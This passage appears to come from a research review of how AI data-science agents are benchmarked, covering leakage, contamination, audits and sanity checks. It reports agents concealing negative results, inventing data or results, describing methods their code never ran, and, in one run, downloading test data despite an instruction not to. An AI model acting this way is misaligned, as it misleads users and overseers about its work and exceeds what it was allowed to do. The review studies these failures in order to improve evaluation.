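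MLEvolve's 61.3% has a standard error of 1.3 points, which covers only differences between runs. More runs would reduce that error but would still measure performance only on these 75 contests. If the contests were a random sample of similar ones, the choice of contests would add a standard error of about √(0.613 × 0.387 / 75), or 5.6 points. Comparisons between agents are more precise than this suggests, because all of them face the same contests. The rise from 17% to over 60% is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the gaps between neighbouring entries could be.

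## Do higher scores go with sounder methods?

A score can hold up in run after run and still come from a faulty analysis. Suppose researchers measure the activity of 10,000 genes in 100 patients, half of whom have a disease, and none of the genes has anything to do with it. An agent has to predict who is ill, and it works like this:

1. It picks the 20 genes that correlate most strongly with the disease across all 100 patients.
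2. It splits the patients into 80 for training and 20 for testing.
3. It fits a model to the 80, using only the chosen genes, and tests the model on the other 20.

Using the test patients to help choose the genes inflates the test score, even though the model never trains on those patients. With 10,000 genes to choose from, chance alone gives the best 20 a correlation of about 0.34 with the disease, and the correlation holds among the test patients because they helped to choose those genes. A model that adds up the activity of the 20 genes, with a minus sign for those that are less active in ill patients, would classify roughly 94% of the test patients correctly but only about half of any new patients.

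The remedy is to split the data first and choose the genes using only the 80 training patients. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and other applied research, also warns that if the procedure still beats chance on randomly shuffled outcomes, information is leaking.

Whether this mistake raises a benchmark score depends on who holds the test answers. On MLE-bench, the agent doesn't have them, so it can't use them to choose features. The mistake then inflates only the agent's own validation score, and may lower the hidden score by leading the agent to keep a bad model. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), for example, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it got in 26 of the 28 runs with a leaky random split. But when an agent splits the data itself and then writes a report, readers see the inflated score as the result.

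### How much does leakage add?

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of five common mistakes in ordinary statistical models, without agents. Sharma ran every combination of eight datasets, three model types and five random splits with and without each mistake, which makes 600 pairs.

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, computed on all rows | +2.42 |
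| Choosing features on all rows | +1.93 |
| Leaving copies of some test rows in the training set | +1.52 |
| Rescaling the features using all rows | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with the median of all rows | −0.11 |

The first three mistakes, which let the model use test answers, also raised apparent accuracy by 1.18 to 2.21 points. The last two let it use only the other columns of the test rows and had almost no effect on the score. A strict auditor would count all five as methodological failures, so the number of failures in an agent's work is a poor guide to how inflated its score is.

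The gains vary widely around these averages. In the first mistake, a test row's own answer makes up about 1/c of the average for a category with c rows, so small categories leak more. Sharma used random categories, which can't help a model without the leak. With logistic regression, they added 5.87 points at about two rows per category, but only 0.61 at fifty. The gain also depends on the type of model. Copies of test rows added 2.55 points for random forests, which can single out very specific cases, and 0.65 for logistic regression.

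These effects may be small partly because the datasets were easy. On four of the eight, an ordinary model without leakage already had an AUROC above 0.98, so a leak could raise it by less than 0.02. Sharma also left out leaks through time, through people who appear in both the training and test sets, and through variables recorded after the outcome, and warns that real leaks can have far larger effects.

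The hospital data that Bao and colleagues used are an example of this. Late variables doubled the AUPRC of the agent's model to 0.28, while a separately designed expert model that used only information available at admission scored 0.120 and passed every check in the audit. Anyone choosing by score would have picked the unsound model. Even without the late variables, the agent's model scored slightly higher than the expert model, so the rest of its analysis was apparently no worse.

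### What do audits of agents' work find?

The most direct evidence on whether higher scores go with sounder methods is an October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks. However, the public account of it in SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) consists of two short summaries by language models. According to both, most of the agents' solutions contained at least one methodological failure, such as data leakage or improper validation, and this was also true for agents with stronger models and more complex scaffolds. According to one of them, leakage went with higher reported accuracy.

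Neither summary includes the failure rate, the size of the correlation or how the researchers identified failures, so this evidence is weak. The correlation could also have several causes. Leakage may have raised the scores, or it may have been more common on easy tasks. If "reported accuracy" means the agents' own validation scores, a positive correlation is expected and doesn't show that leaky solutions do better on hidden data.

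Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, offer far more detail, though on scientific research instead of routine data analysis. They turned published papers into 100 tasks. The agent learned what earlier work had found and what remained unexplained, but not what the paper concluded. Thirty tasks had a numerical target and 70 were open-ended. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, which gave 800 runs. An AI judge then went through the code, logs, data and report of each run, looking for 45 kinds of failure. These were among the results:

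| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious problem in its own work and left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| It overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| It drew a conclusion that its method doesn't support | 77.5% |
| It described a method that its code doesn't carry out | 72.1% |
| It used circular validation or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| It succeeded for the wrong reason | 43.8% |

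The last row matters most for benchmarks, because a program that checks only the answer would give these runs credit. In one of them, an agent using MiniMax-M3 matched the numbers in a published paper through a leak it had created. Readers normally take agreement with a published result as a sign that an analysis is right, so the match would have hidden the leak.

Two other runs show how poorly a score can reflect the work behind it. One task asked for a model that learns to solve differential equations from example data. For one of the equations, the task's documentation mentioned the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data and got almost no error. The formula was correct, but the point of the task was to learn the solution from data, which the agent didn't do.

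In the second run, the agent worked honestly and reported numbers a reader could trust, but it scored badly. It had to recover unknown physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. It trained real models for all six and beat the reference on four, but a score of −12.1 on one problem lowered the average to −1.96. The agent noticed the low score and tried once to fix it. When that failed, it made the poor decision to spend its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead.

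Better models had somewhat fewer kinds of failure per run. The judge found 16 on average, ranging from 14 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-Max. The difference was much larger for invented results, which appeared in 3 of Opus's 100 runs and 36 of Qwen's. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight combinations. If this holds for data-science agents, a stronger model will make up fewer numbers but will still often draw conclusions that its work doesn't support.

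Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than to any particular scaffold. Their design can't separate the two, because each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code.

The exact rates are uncertain as well. In the 50 runs that human experts labelled, about 85% of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and the judge found 81% of the failures the experts had found. But the team had used the same 50 runs to refine its categories, so the judge may be less accurate on the other 750. Runs also averaged 16 kinds of failure each, which suggests a strict standard under which a run can fail in several ways and still reach a useful result.

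A study of AI-written papers found problems at a similar rate. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers by nine agents and found integrity defects in 114, or 84%. No paper met all the criteria that scientists had set, and only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. If passing means having no defects, those three produced all 21 clean papers, so the choice of agent mattered much more than it did for unsupported claims in Fei and colleagues' study.

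*Automating ML for Science* (2026) used three AI auditors from different companies to check 40 runs in which agents tried to improve machine-learning models for science. None of the auditors flagged any of the runs. All three recognised cheating in five earlier runs where the researchers already knew about it, but their instructions listed four kinds of cheating taken from those five runs. They might therefore have missed an honest mistake, such as choosing features before splitting the data. The result is good evidence against deliberate gaming in the 40 runs, but weaker evidence that the agents' methods were sound.

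### Four pitfalls in AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) set up experiments to provoke particular mistakes in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research project from an idea to a written paper. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a model has to learn the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a row of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

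Luo and colleagues first checked whether the systems would pick easy benchmarks to look good. Each system could choose four of 20 datasets with meaningless names, and saw the best previous score on each. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets. Without the previous scores, that share fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected if it chose at random.

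To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on the flipped labels, so a system that hasn't seen the test labels can score at most 80% or 70%, respectively. A system that scores well above that has probably seen them.

Neither system did this, but both sometimes used partial or invented datasets without disclosing it. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71%, above the 70% limit, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. This can raise the score because, in a smaller sample, fewer than 30% of the labels may be wrong by chance. Another run made up its own data to save time and scored only 66%, so a reader who looked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed it. The papers that the system wrote about these two runs mentioned neither change. The AI Scientist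 v2 used partial or invented datasets in several runs and did not always disclose this, and some of its scores also exceeded the limit.

For the third pitfall, misuse of metrics, the systems had two equally valid measures of accuracy that gave conflicting results on the test data. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately reported the more flattering one. The choice was arbitrary and depended on which measure the instructions listed first. The systems also sometimes replaced the requested measures with others.

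Both systems showed the fourth pitfall, selective reporting. Each has a step that decides which experiments go into the paper. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results now had the best test result. When each system chose again, both systematically favoured high test scores, even when the other results were weak.

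Here, the scaffold itself gives the model feedback from the test set. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, so the rates of other mistakes may be out of date. But a newer model in the same scaffold would still have access to the test scores when selecting what to report.

Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for the four pitfalls. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The papers the system wrote evidently left out most of the information needed to tell a sound project from an unsound one.

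### Would people do better?

Leakage was a problem in human research long before agents. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recounts that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan catalogued 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leakage. One common form comes from preparing the data before splitting them. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that the remedy is well known but rare in published code. Agents may have learned this mistake because language models learn to program from published code.

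When one outcome is rare, analysts often create artificial cases by blending similar real ones. In research on births, for example, Vandewiele and colleagues showed that doing this before splitting the data into training and test sets puts close matches to test cases in the training set, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

The 294 papers and the audits of agents don't show whether agents are more careless than people. The 294 papers are only the known cases, so we can't tell from them what share of all papers has the problem. Fei and colleagues do report percentages, but these come from a checklist of 45 failures that nobody applied to the papers behind the tasks.

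In a fair test, people and agents would do the same tasks, and the same reviewers would check all the work without knowing who did it. No such study seems to exist for data science. The audits by Luo and colleagues and by Fei and colleagues covered only agents.

Published papers are a poor substitute for a human comparison group. Researchers have usually dropped the projects that failed, and peer reviewers have caught some of the mistakes in the rest, while an audit of agents typically includes every run. People also rarely keep a full record of what they tried. Luo and colleagues' auditor did little better than chance when it had no logs, so human work could look cleaner just because the evidence is missing.

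Using AI to audit human work at scale introduces errors of its own. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in a detailed check of 659 published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of these supposed errors. The first was a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey found the wording perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and judged that the AI's correction relied too heavily on a single calibration that the field generally avoids.

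Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's mistakes. Torrey checked too few to show how many, but the case is a reason for caution about any failure rate produced by an AI judge, including the rates for agents. A judge that raises too many false alarms could still be used to compare people and agents if it raised them equally often for both. Experts would have to check a sample of its judgments for each group to find out whether it does.

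## How well do agents do on tests built to close the shortcuts?

Most audits start from an existing benchmark, remove one shortcut and measure how far the scores fall. Other researchers have built new tests to prevent shortcuts, using disguised data, new questions or hidden scores. If agents had only become better at exploiting old benchmarks, they would do badly on these tests, and newer models would do no better than older ones.

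### Market data without names or dates

Language models have read a lot about past booms and crashes, so an agent that knows which market and year it is looking at can "predict" prices from memory. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (November 2026) describes a test that hides the market and the year. Its authors, David Bencsik, Vince Velkey and Zoltán Udvarnoki of Everesteer, run the platform that supplied the data and built the model that agents try to beat there, so they have an interest in the data looking like a fair and demanding test.

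Each row describes one futures market on one trading day with 178 numerical features. Futures are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. The agent has to rank the markets by their return over the next 20 trading days, adjusted for how much each price normally swings. It gets the answers for the training period only. A practice year follows after a gap of 41 trading days, and four test rounds of about a year each follow after another gap. Without the first gap, the last training answers would reveal something about the practice year, because the answer for one day depends on prices up to 21 trading days later.

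Bencsik and colleagues also left a file of false answers where an agent searching the computer would find it. An agent that copied from the file would have matched them, but no run did so more often than expected by chance.

Four Claude models were each tested on ten prompts, with five runs per prompt. The first prompt specifies a simple model and leaves only the choice of features to the agent, while the last contains little more than the instruction to "train a model which scores high". The score is the average daily rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the markets. Guessing scores about 0, and even good models score low because returns are mostly unpredictable.

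Of the 200 runs, 184 produced valid predictions, and all 184 scored above zero over the four test rounds. This is good evidence of real skill, since the agents had no names, dates or test answers to work from. The median scores were:

| Model | Simple recipe | Three freest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.115 | 0.116 |
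| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

With a fixed recipe, the four models did about equally well. Fable and Opus improved when they could design the analysis themselves, which is where a better analyst should have an advantage. But the differences between models are uncertain, because the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs on seven of the ten prompts, and none of the differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Haiku is also both smaller and older, so its low score is weak evidence of progress over time.

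The models differed more clearly in how accurately they estimated their own scores. In 39 of the 162 valid runs with a reported validation score, that score exceeded the true one by more than 0.2, a large gap when true scores are around 0.1. Sonnet accounted for 18 of these runs, Haiku for 16, Opus for 5 and Fable for none. Most of these agents had validated on randomly chosen days, whose neighbours in the training data have almost the same features and answers. In the 115 runs that validated on a later period, the reported score was typically close to the true one. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the problem with random days and chose a better split.

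The practice year was misleading because markets behaved differently in it than in the training period. In 96% of valid runs, the model scored below zero in the practice year, although nearly all of these models did well in every test round. In a second set of experiments, agents could see their practice scores and then stake virtual money on their models. Eight agents reversed their predictions because of the practice score, five of them against their own validation results. They lost 24 of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions, while agents lost only 16 of the other 714 stakes. The eight agents had trusted a public score from one unusual year over a much longer history, but they had not cheated.

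None of the agents in these experiments beat the platform's own model, which earned a virtual return of 28.2%. With the same prompts, Opus 5.5 averaged 20.2%, Kimi K3 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2%. Half of the GPT agents never staked anything, but that explains only part of the gap. If the GPT agents that took part in every round had staked their whole balance, they would have earned 7.3%, compared with 19.9% for Opus.

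Hiding names and dates doesn't rule out every use of memory. A model might still recognise a period from the features alone, which Bencsik and colleagues didn't test. All the runs also use the same market history, so the results may not hold in other market conditions.

### Newer models on cleaned-up and new questions

Nie and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without the data and wrote 90 new questions based on eight biology papers. One expert wrote each question and solved it. A second expert then tried to solve it with only the question and the data, and the question stayed only if their answers matched. Some of the answers are findings reported in the papers, so a model could still have memorized them.

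Nie and colleagues ran older and newer models in the same simple scaffold, with web search switched off:

| Model | QRData, filtered | DAEval, filtered | DABstep, hard | New biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 92.3% | 7.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 89.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.2% | 89.5% | 13.2% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 90.9% | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 91.7% | 37.0% | 42.2% |

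On the filtered QRData and DAEval, GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. DAEval may have little room left for improvement, but QRData has plenty. Progress is much clearer on DABstep's hard questions, which take many steps and have mostly secret answers, although GPT-5.1 scored less than half as high as GPT-5 on them. The biology scores rise a little, but each is based on 90 questions and has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

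The highest biology score was 43.3%, from Kimi K2. Nie and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by each of four models. Between 85% and 96% of the failures came from misunderstanding the biology or misusing specialised biology software. On general questions, most failures came from weak statistics or planning. An agent that does well on general data analysis may therefore lack the knowledge to analyse data in a particular field.

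### Business data

Private data give a model less chance to remember an answer. Sun and colleagues based 102 of their 344 tasks on anonymised business data from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company where some of them work. These include predicting which loans will go bad and which customers will pay. The other 242 use public datasets, but a language model and human experts wrote new tasks for them, so there was no published solution to copy.

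The best agent, Kimi K2.5 in Codex, averaged 51.7% across the five business fields and 46.8% across the ten public ones. All twelve combinations of model and scaffold did better on the business fields, so agents clearly keep at least some of their skill on data that few models can have seen. But the public tasks are probably harder, because they require an average of 22 to 30 different operations, depending on the field, compared with 13 to 21 for the business tasks. So we can't tell from this comparison how much familiarity with public data helps.

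Nor can it show progress over time, because Sun and colleagues tested only one model from each company.

### Analysis that takes more than one question

Analysts usually get a series of requests that depend on earlier ones. For example, a manager may define "active users" as those with at least ten sessions, raise the threshold to twenty the following week, and then ask for an old result under the original definition. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 68 such series, built from public Kaggle notebooks and averaging 33 requests each.

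The notebooks are public, but the requests are new and the answers are often lists of several exact numbers. Without the data, GPT-5.4 got 1.7% right and DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.2%, so this benchmark closes the shortcut of answering without the data, which still earned more than half of the normal score on QRData. With the data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.5%, GPT-5.4 43.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.6%, Kimi K2.6 39.7% and DeepSeek 32.0%. These scores are much stronger evidence of analysis than similar scores on QRData would be.

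Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a session. Xu and colleagues found that the most common error was carrying forward a wrong result from an earlier request. One mistake can therefore make many later answers wrong, so the drop doesn't mean that later requests are that much harder. If an agent handled each step correctly 97% of the time, and every answer depended on all the earlier ones, it would have a 37% chance of being right at the 33rd request (0.97³³).

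The agents also did less checking as a session went on, taking fewer steps per request. Restarting the code environment partway through slightly helped sessions that were going badly, since it forced the agent to rebuild its work, but it hurt those that were going well.

On 12 of the sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in OpenAI's Codex with high reasoning effort and 57.0% in the simple scaffold. Codex may have had an advantage because Xu and colleagues used it to write most of the tasks and check the answers. The models are all from about the same time, so the test doesn't show whether newer models are better.

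### A large jump that may not be better analysis

The largest gain between model generations comes from a test on a real computer desktop. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 275 tasks to complete by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, with at most 15 actions per task. A program then checks the files, charts and models the agent produced, so an agent can't pass by describing an analysis it never carried out. A language model helps judge about 10% of the tasks.

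| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% |
| Three people | 85.1% |

Claude Sonnet's score rose from 9.2% to 56.7% in one generation, but better data analysis is unlikely to be the main reason. Sonnet 4.5, the older model, matched or beat GPT-4o on nearly every test in Nie and colleagues' experiment, yet completed far fewer tasks here, probably because it had trouble operating the computer. The newer model evidently does that much better, which is useful for desktop work.

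Some of the weaker results reflect errors in analysis. Rahman and colleagues reviewed failed runs and found that GPT-4o failed mainly because it misread or misused the screen, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 also made errors in their code and reasoning. Allowing GPT-4o 50 actions instead of 15 raised its score by only about one point.

The datasets are mostly public and often popular, so a model may have seen similar analyses in training. Some pass marks are also low. For example, a classifier may need an accuracy of only 0.7, so adequate and excellent classifiers both pass.

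### Prediction with a hidden score

For prediction tasks, Nie and colleagues collected finished Kaggle contests that still accept entries, so that Kaggle scores the agent's file and researchers don't need to keep the answers near the agent. The contests date from 2017 to 2025, and a model could have read winning solutions to many of them in training.

Agents did poorly on the hard contests. Most models produced a valid submission more than 60% of the time, but none won medals in more than 4.8% of contests. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 42 contests, so 4.8% would mean medals in two contests. The best model, GPT-5.1, beat the median human entry in 14.3% of contests. Agents often stopped at the first solution that worked. In some image contests, for instance, they submitted predictions based on a median instead of training a model on the images.

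These results show that having public solutions in the training data isn't enough to win medals. They don't contradict the high medal rates that newer systems get on MLE-bench, because they come from 2025 models using a basic scaffold on difficult contests.

One comparison points to real skill. On 38 easier contests, GPT-5.1 beat 45.7% of human entries on average with no extra reasoning, 55.7% with medium reasoning effort and 60.4% with high. The model's training was the same each time, so new knowledge can't explain the improvement, though extra reasoning might help it recall more of what it read in training.

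A more recent test, Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026), runs agents for a full day. It has 29 open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training images or making a language model run faster. Agents can submit as often as they like and see a validation score each time, but they never see the hidden test score. They have no internet access, and the grader runs in a separate container. These restrictions close most routes to the answers, though an agent can still use methods it remembers from training. Some of the tasks are also closer to engineering than to data analysis.

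Bespoke Labs converts each hidden score into a reward, on which a simple baseline gets about 0 and a strong reference solution usually gets 0.5. The final figure is the average reward over the run, weighted by time:

average reward = (r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …) / T

where r is the hidden-test reward of the solution with the best validation score so far, t is how long the agent held it, and T is the total time. An agent that holds 0.2 for six hours and 0.6 for the other eighteen gets (0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 18) / 24 = 0.5. If a change improves the validation score but makes the solution worse on hidden data, the agent loses reward.

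The agents' hidden test scores kept rising through the day, so the agents weren't just fitting the validation data. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, and then Claude Fable 5.1's solutions were better on average. The measure counts the whole run, so Fable didn't overtake Astra on it until about hour 22, and then only narrowly.

Across models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the hidden score (−0.26). The correlation should have been positive if agents made progress mainly by trying many variations until one got lucky. Bespoke Labs also had a language model classify 200 rounds of work from each agent. In 55.5% of its rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted the settings of an existing method, compared with 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0% for Fable 5.1. These counts may understate Fable's tuning, because it sometimes tested several variants privately before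 submitting one.

In another experiment, Bespoke Labs condensed lessons from the agents' long runs into one sentence and gave it to a new, shorter run. On 22 tasks, this hint raised Claude Opus 5's average hidden-test reward from 0.441 to 0.547. Its full-length runs reached 0.592, so the hint produced about 70% of their improvement. As with the short summaries that Bertran and colleagues tested, this suggests most of the improvement came from finding a better method, though that method could still be a trick that works only on that task.

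### Contests that are still open

The CoMind agent, which used public notebooks, beat an average of 92.6% of human competitors in contests that were still open.

People working with agents have done even better:

- In March 2026, a competitor used agents to produce the winning entry in a Kaggle contest on which telecom customers would leave. According to NVIDIA, which published the competitor's account and sells the graphics cards that such work needs, the entry combined 150 models chosen from 850.
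- Lukyanenko, in *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, describes a three-month contest on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells. Agents wrote essentially all of the code, and the team came 93rd out of more than 6,000.

In both cases, a person guided the work. Lukyanenko decided what to try next, often after using an AI research tool to look for papers, and left most of the programming and debugging to the agents. The agents' share of the credit is therefore unclear. People are also more likely to write about a medal than about a failure, so two successes can't show how often this approach works.

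The human competition has also changed since the contests in MLE-bench. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day contest in October 2025 in which the 29 teams could use any AI tools they wanted. Such teams are harder for an agent to beat because they can use agents too.

Even an agent that finds a good solution may not submit it. *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, by the contest host DrivenData, ranks each agent it tested twice, once on the solution the agent chose and once on the best it had produced. Agents often overfitted without detecting it and submitted a version that did well on the training data but scored worse on the leaderboard than one they had already built. DrivenData notes that some human competitors make the same mistake.

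## Which measurement practices can tell the two apart?

To tell better analysis from exploitation, an evaluator can change one condition of a test and see how much of an agent's score remains, or how much of its lead over an older agent. Eight practices do this or make it easier:

| Practice | What it isolates | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the data | answers that need no analysis | one short run per question | whether the agent uses the data when it has them |
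| Use fresh or disguised tasks | memorised or published solutions | experts' time | shortcuts that the new tasks share with the old ones |
| Score once on a hidden test set | tuning to the test answers | some labelled data and a secure place to keep them | flaws that the hidden data share with the visible data |
| Include data with no signal | findings that don't depend on the data | roughly 10 to 200 runs per question | real patterns that the agent misinterprets |
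| Cross models with scaffolds | the model's share of a gain | every model in every scaffold | what each model read in training |
| Repeat the runs | chance | several times the computing | errors that recur in every run |
| Read the trajectories | how the agent got its result | reading time and false alarms | anything the record leaves out |
| Disclose the conditions | differences in hardware, outside knowledge and feedback | almost nothing | false statements |

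### How many fresh tasks are enough?

In the example of inflation, the old agent, A, scored 40% on a public benchmark and the new agent, B, scored 60%. If their clean scores of 35% and 45% come from 100 fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty, the best estimate is still that half of the 20-point gain is better analysis.

That estimate is very uncertain. If the agents' results are independent, the standard error of the 10-point difference is

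√(0.35 × 0.65 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 6.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 23.5 points, so B may be no better than A, or the whole 20-point gain may be real. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.4 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 17, so B is very likely the better analyst.

Giving both agents the same tasks can narrow the interval at no extra cost, because they will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. If A alone solves a share a of the n tasks and B alone solves a share b, the standard error is

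√((a + b − (b − a)²) / n)

Suppose both agents solve the same 28 of the 100 tasks, A alone solves another 7, and B alone solves another 17. The scores are still 35% and 45%, but the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points instead of 6.9.

Showing that the other half of the gain was exploitation takes more tasks. If the public benchmark also has 100 tasks, B's lead there has a standard error of 6.9 points too. The drop in the lead from 20 points to 10 then has a standard error of √(6.9² + 6.9²), or 9.8 points, and could easily be chance. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and the drop would be just large enough to be convincing.

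### What counts as fresh?

A task can be new and secret while its answer is already familiar to the model. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination, ordered so that each type survives the usual remedy for the one before it. The examples here are from data science:

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the question or its answer | test labels in the training text | keep the questions private |
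| Derivative | the source behind the question | the paper that reports the finding | control the sources, or require several at once |
| Temporal | the outcome, once it is known | a market crash that the agent has to "predict" | use outcomes that are still unknown |
| Distributional | many tasks with the same pattern | a standard table of customers who leave | change names and numbers, and compare scores |
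| Acquired | the answer, during the run | a winning write-up on the web | isolate the agent and review its trajectory |

A private test set removes only direct contamination. If a company writes secret questions about published studies, a model may still have learned the results in training.

The fourth type, familiarity with a kind of problem, is the most debatable because it can also be called experience. Angulo and colleagues count exposure as contamination only when it lets a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. They recommend choosing harmless changes to the test before scoring, such as new names and numbers, and publishing the scores with and without those changes. They treat a difference larger than chance as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

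Acquired contamination depends on what happens in a particular run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an agent for scientific research and tested it on predicting how mutations affect proteins. They set the test data aside before the work began, kept them out of the agent's workspace and scored only the final model. But the benchmark is public, and in one run the agent downloaded the test data despite an instruction not to. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the web addresses and resumed the run. They also dropped a rival agent, Kosmos, from this comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

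A hidden test set must therefore be inaccessible to the agent everywhere, including on the web. The visible data must also contain no shortcuts, as in BAITBENCH.

### What does an agent find when there is nothing to find?

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested whether an agent's conclusions depend on the data at all. They used 11 datasets from a benchmark called BLADE, each with a yes-or-no question from published research. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they did the following:

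1. They made five versions of the task that shouldn't change a good analyst's answer. One adds irrelevant columns, one replaces the column names with codes, and one mixes up the names but keeps the descriptions. The other two tell the agent that the answer is probably yes, or probably no.
2. They ran the agent 20 times on each version, which gave 100 answers.
3. They shuffled the values within every column separately, which destroys all relationships between columns, and collected another 100 answers in the same way. The right answer is now no.

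The Yes check tests whether the agent reliably says yes to the real data. It draws 10,000 random samples with replacement from the 100 answers and averages each one. The agent passes if fewer than 5% of these averages are 50 or below.

The Overlap check compares the answers on real and shuffled data. If f_real and f_null are smoothed curves of how often each answer occurs, the overlap is

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

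An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. The agent passes the Overlap check if the overlap is below 0.2. Both checks are necessary because an agent that says yes to everything would pass the Yes check, and one that moves from a firm no to a hesitant no could pass the Overlap check.

These are six of the 11 results:

| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
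|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | neither |
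| Do culture and age affect how far children copy others? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, the schools dataset passed only the Yes check, and five passed neither. But at least one run on the real data gave a yes for every dataset. A user who ran the agent once could have got a confident report of an effect that most other runs didn't support.

Failing both checks doesn't mean the agent did badly, because the right answer may be no. Other researchers dispute the hurricane finding, for instance. To test the checks on data where they knew the truth, Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the outcomes with synthetic ones. When the other columns explained none of the variation in the outcome, every dataset failed both checks. As the team raised the explained share to 1% and then 10%, the answers generally became more positive and overlapped less with those on shuffled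 data. The two exceptions were questions about the direction of an effect, where the added signal pointed the other way.

The agent's positive conclusions mostly depended on the data rather than on memorised findings. Most of the shuffled runs kept the original column names, and all of them kept the question, so an agent that repeated a published finding would have said yes to the shuffled data too. The tested agent's average answer on shuffled data was 32 or lower for each of the 11 datasets.

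The agent still sometimes found a strong relationship in shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues found that it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Confidence estimates didn't expose the problem. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the true rate on real data but only 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

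Human analysts also disagree about such questions. When 29 teams studied the football data, 76% of their reports supported a yes answer, compared with 86% of the agent's runs.

The full procedure takes 200 runs per question, but far fewer are often enough. For eight of the 11 datasets, 5 to 10 runs on the real data nearly always led to the same verdict as all 100. The football data needed about 15 runs, and the schools and mortgage data needed 50 to 100 because their average answers were close to 50.

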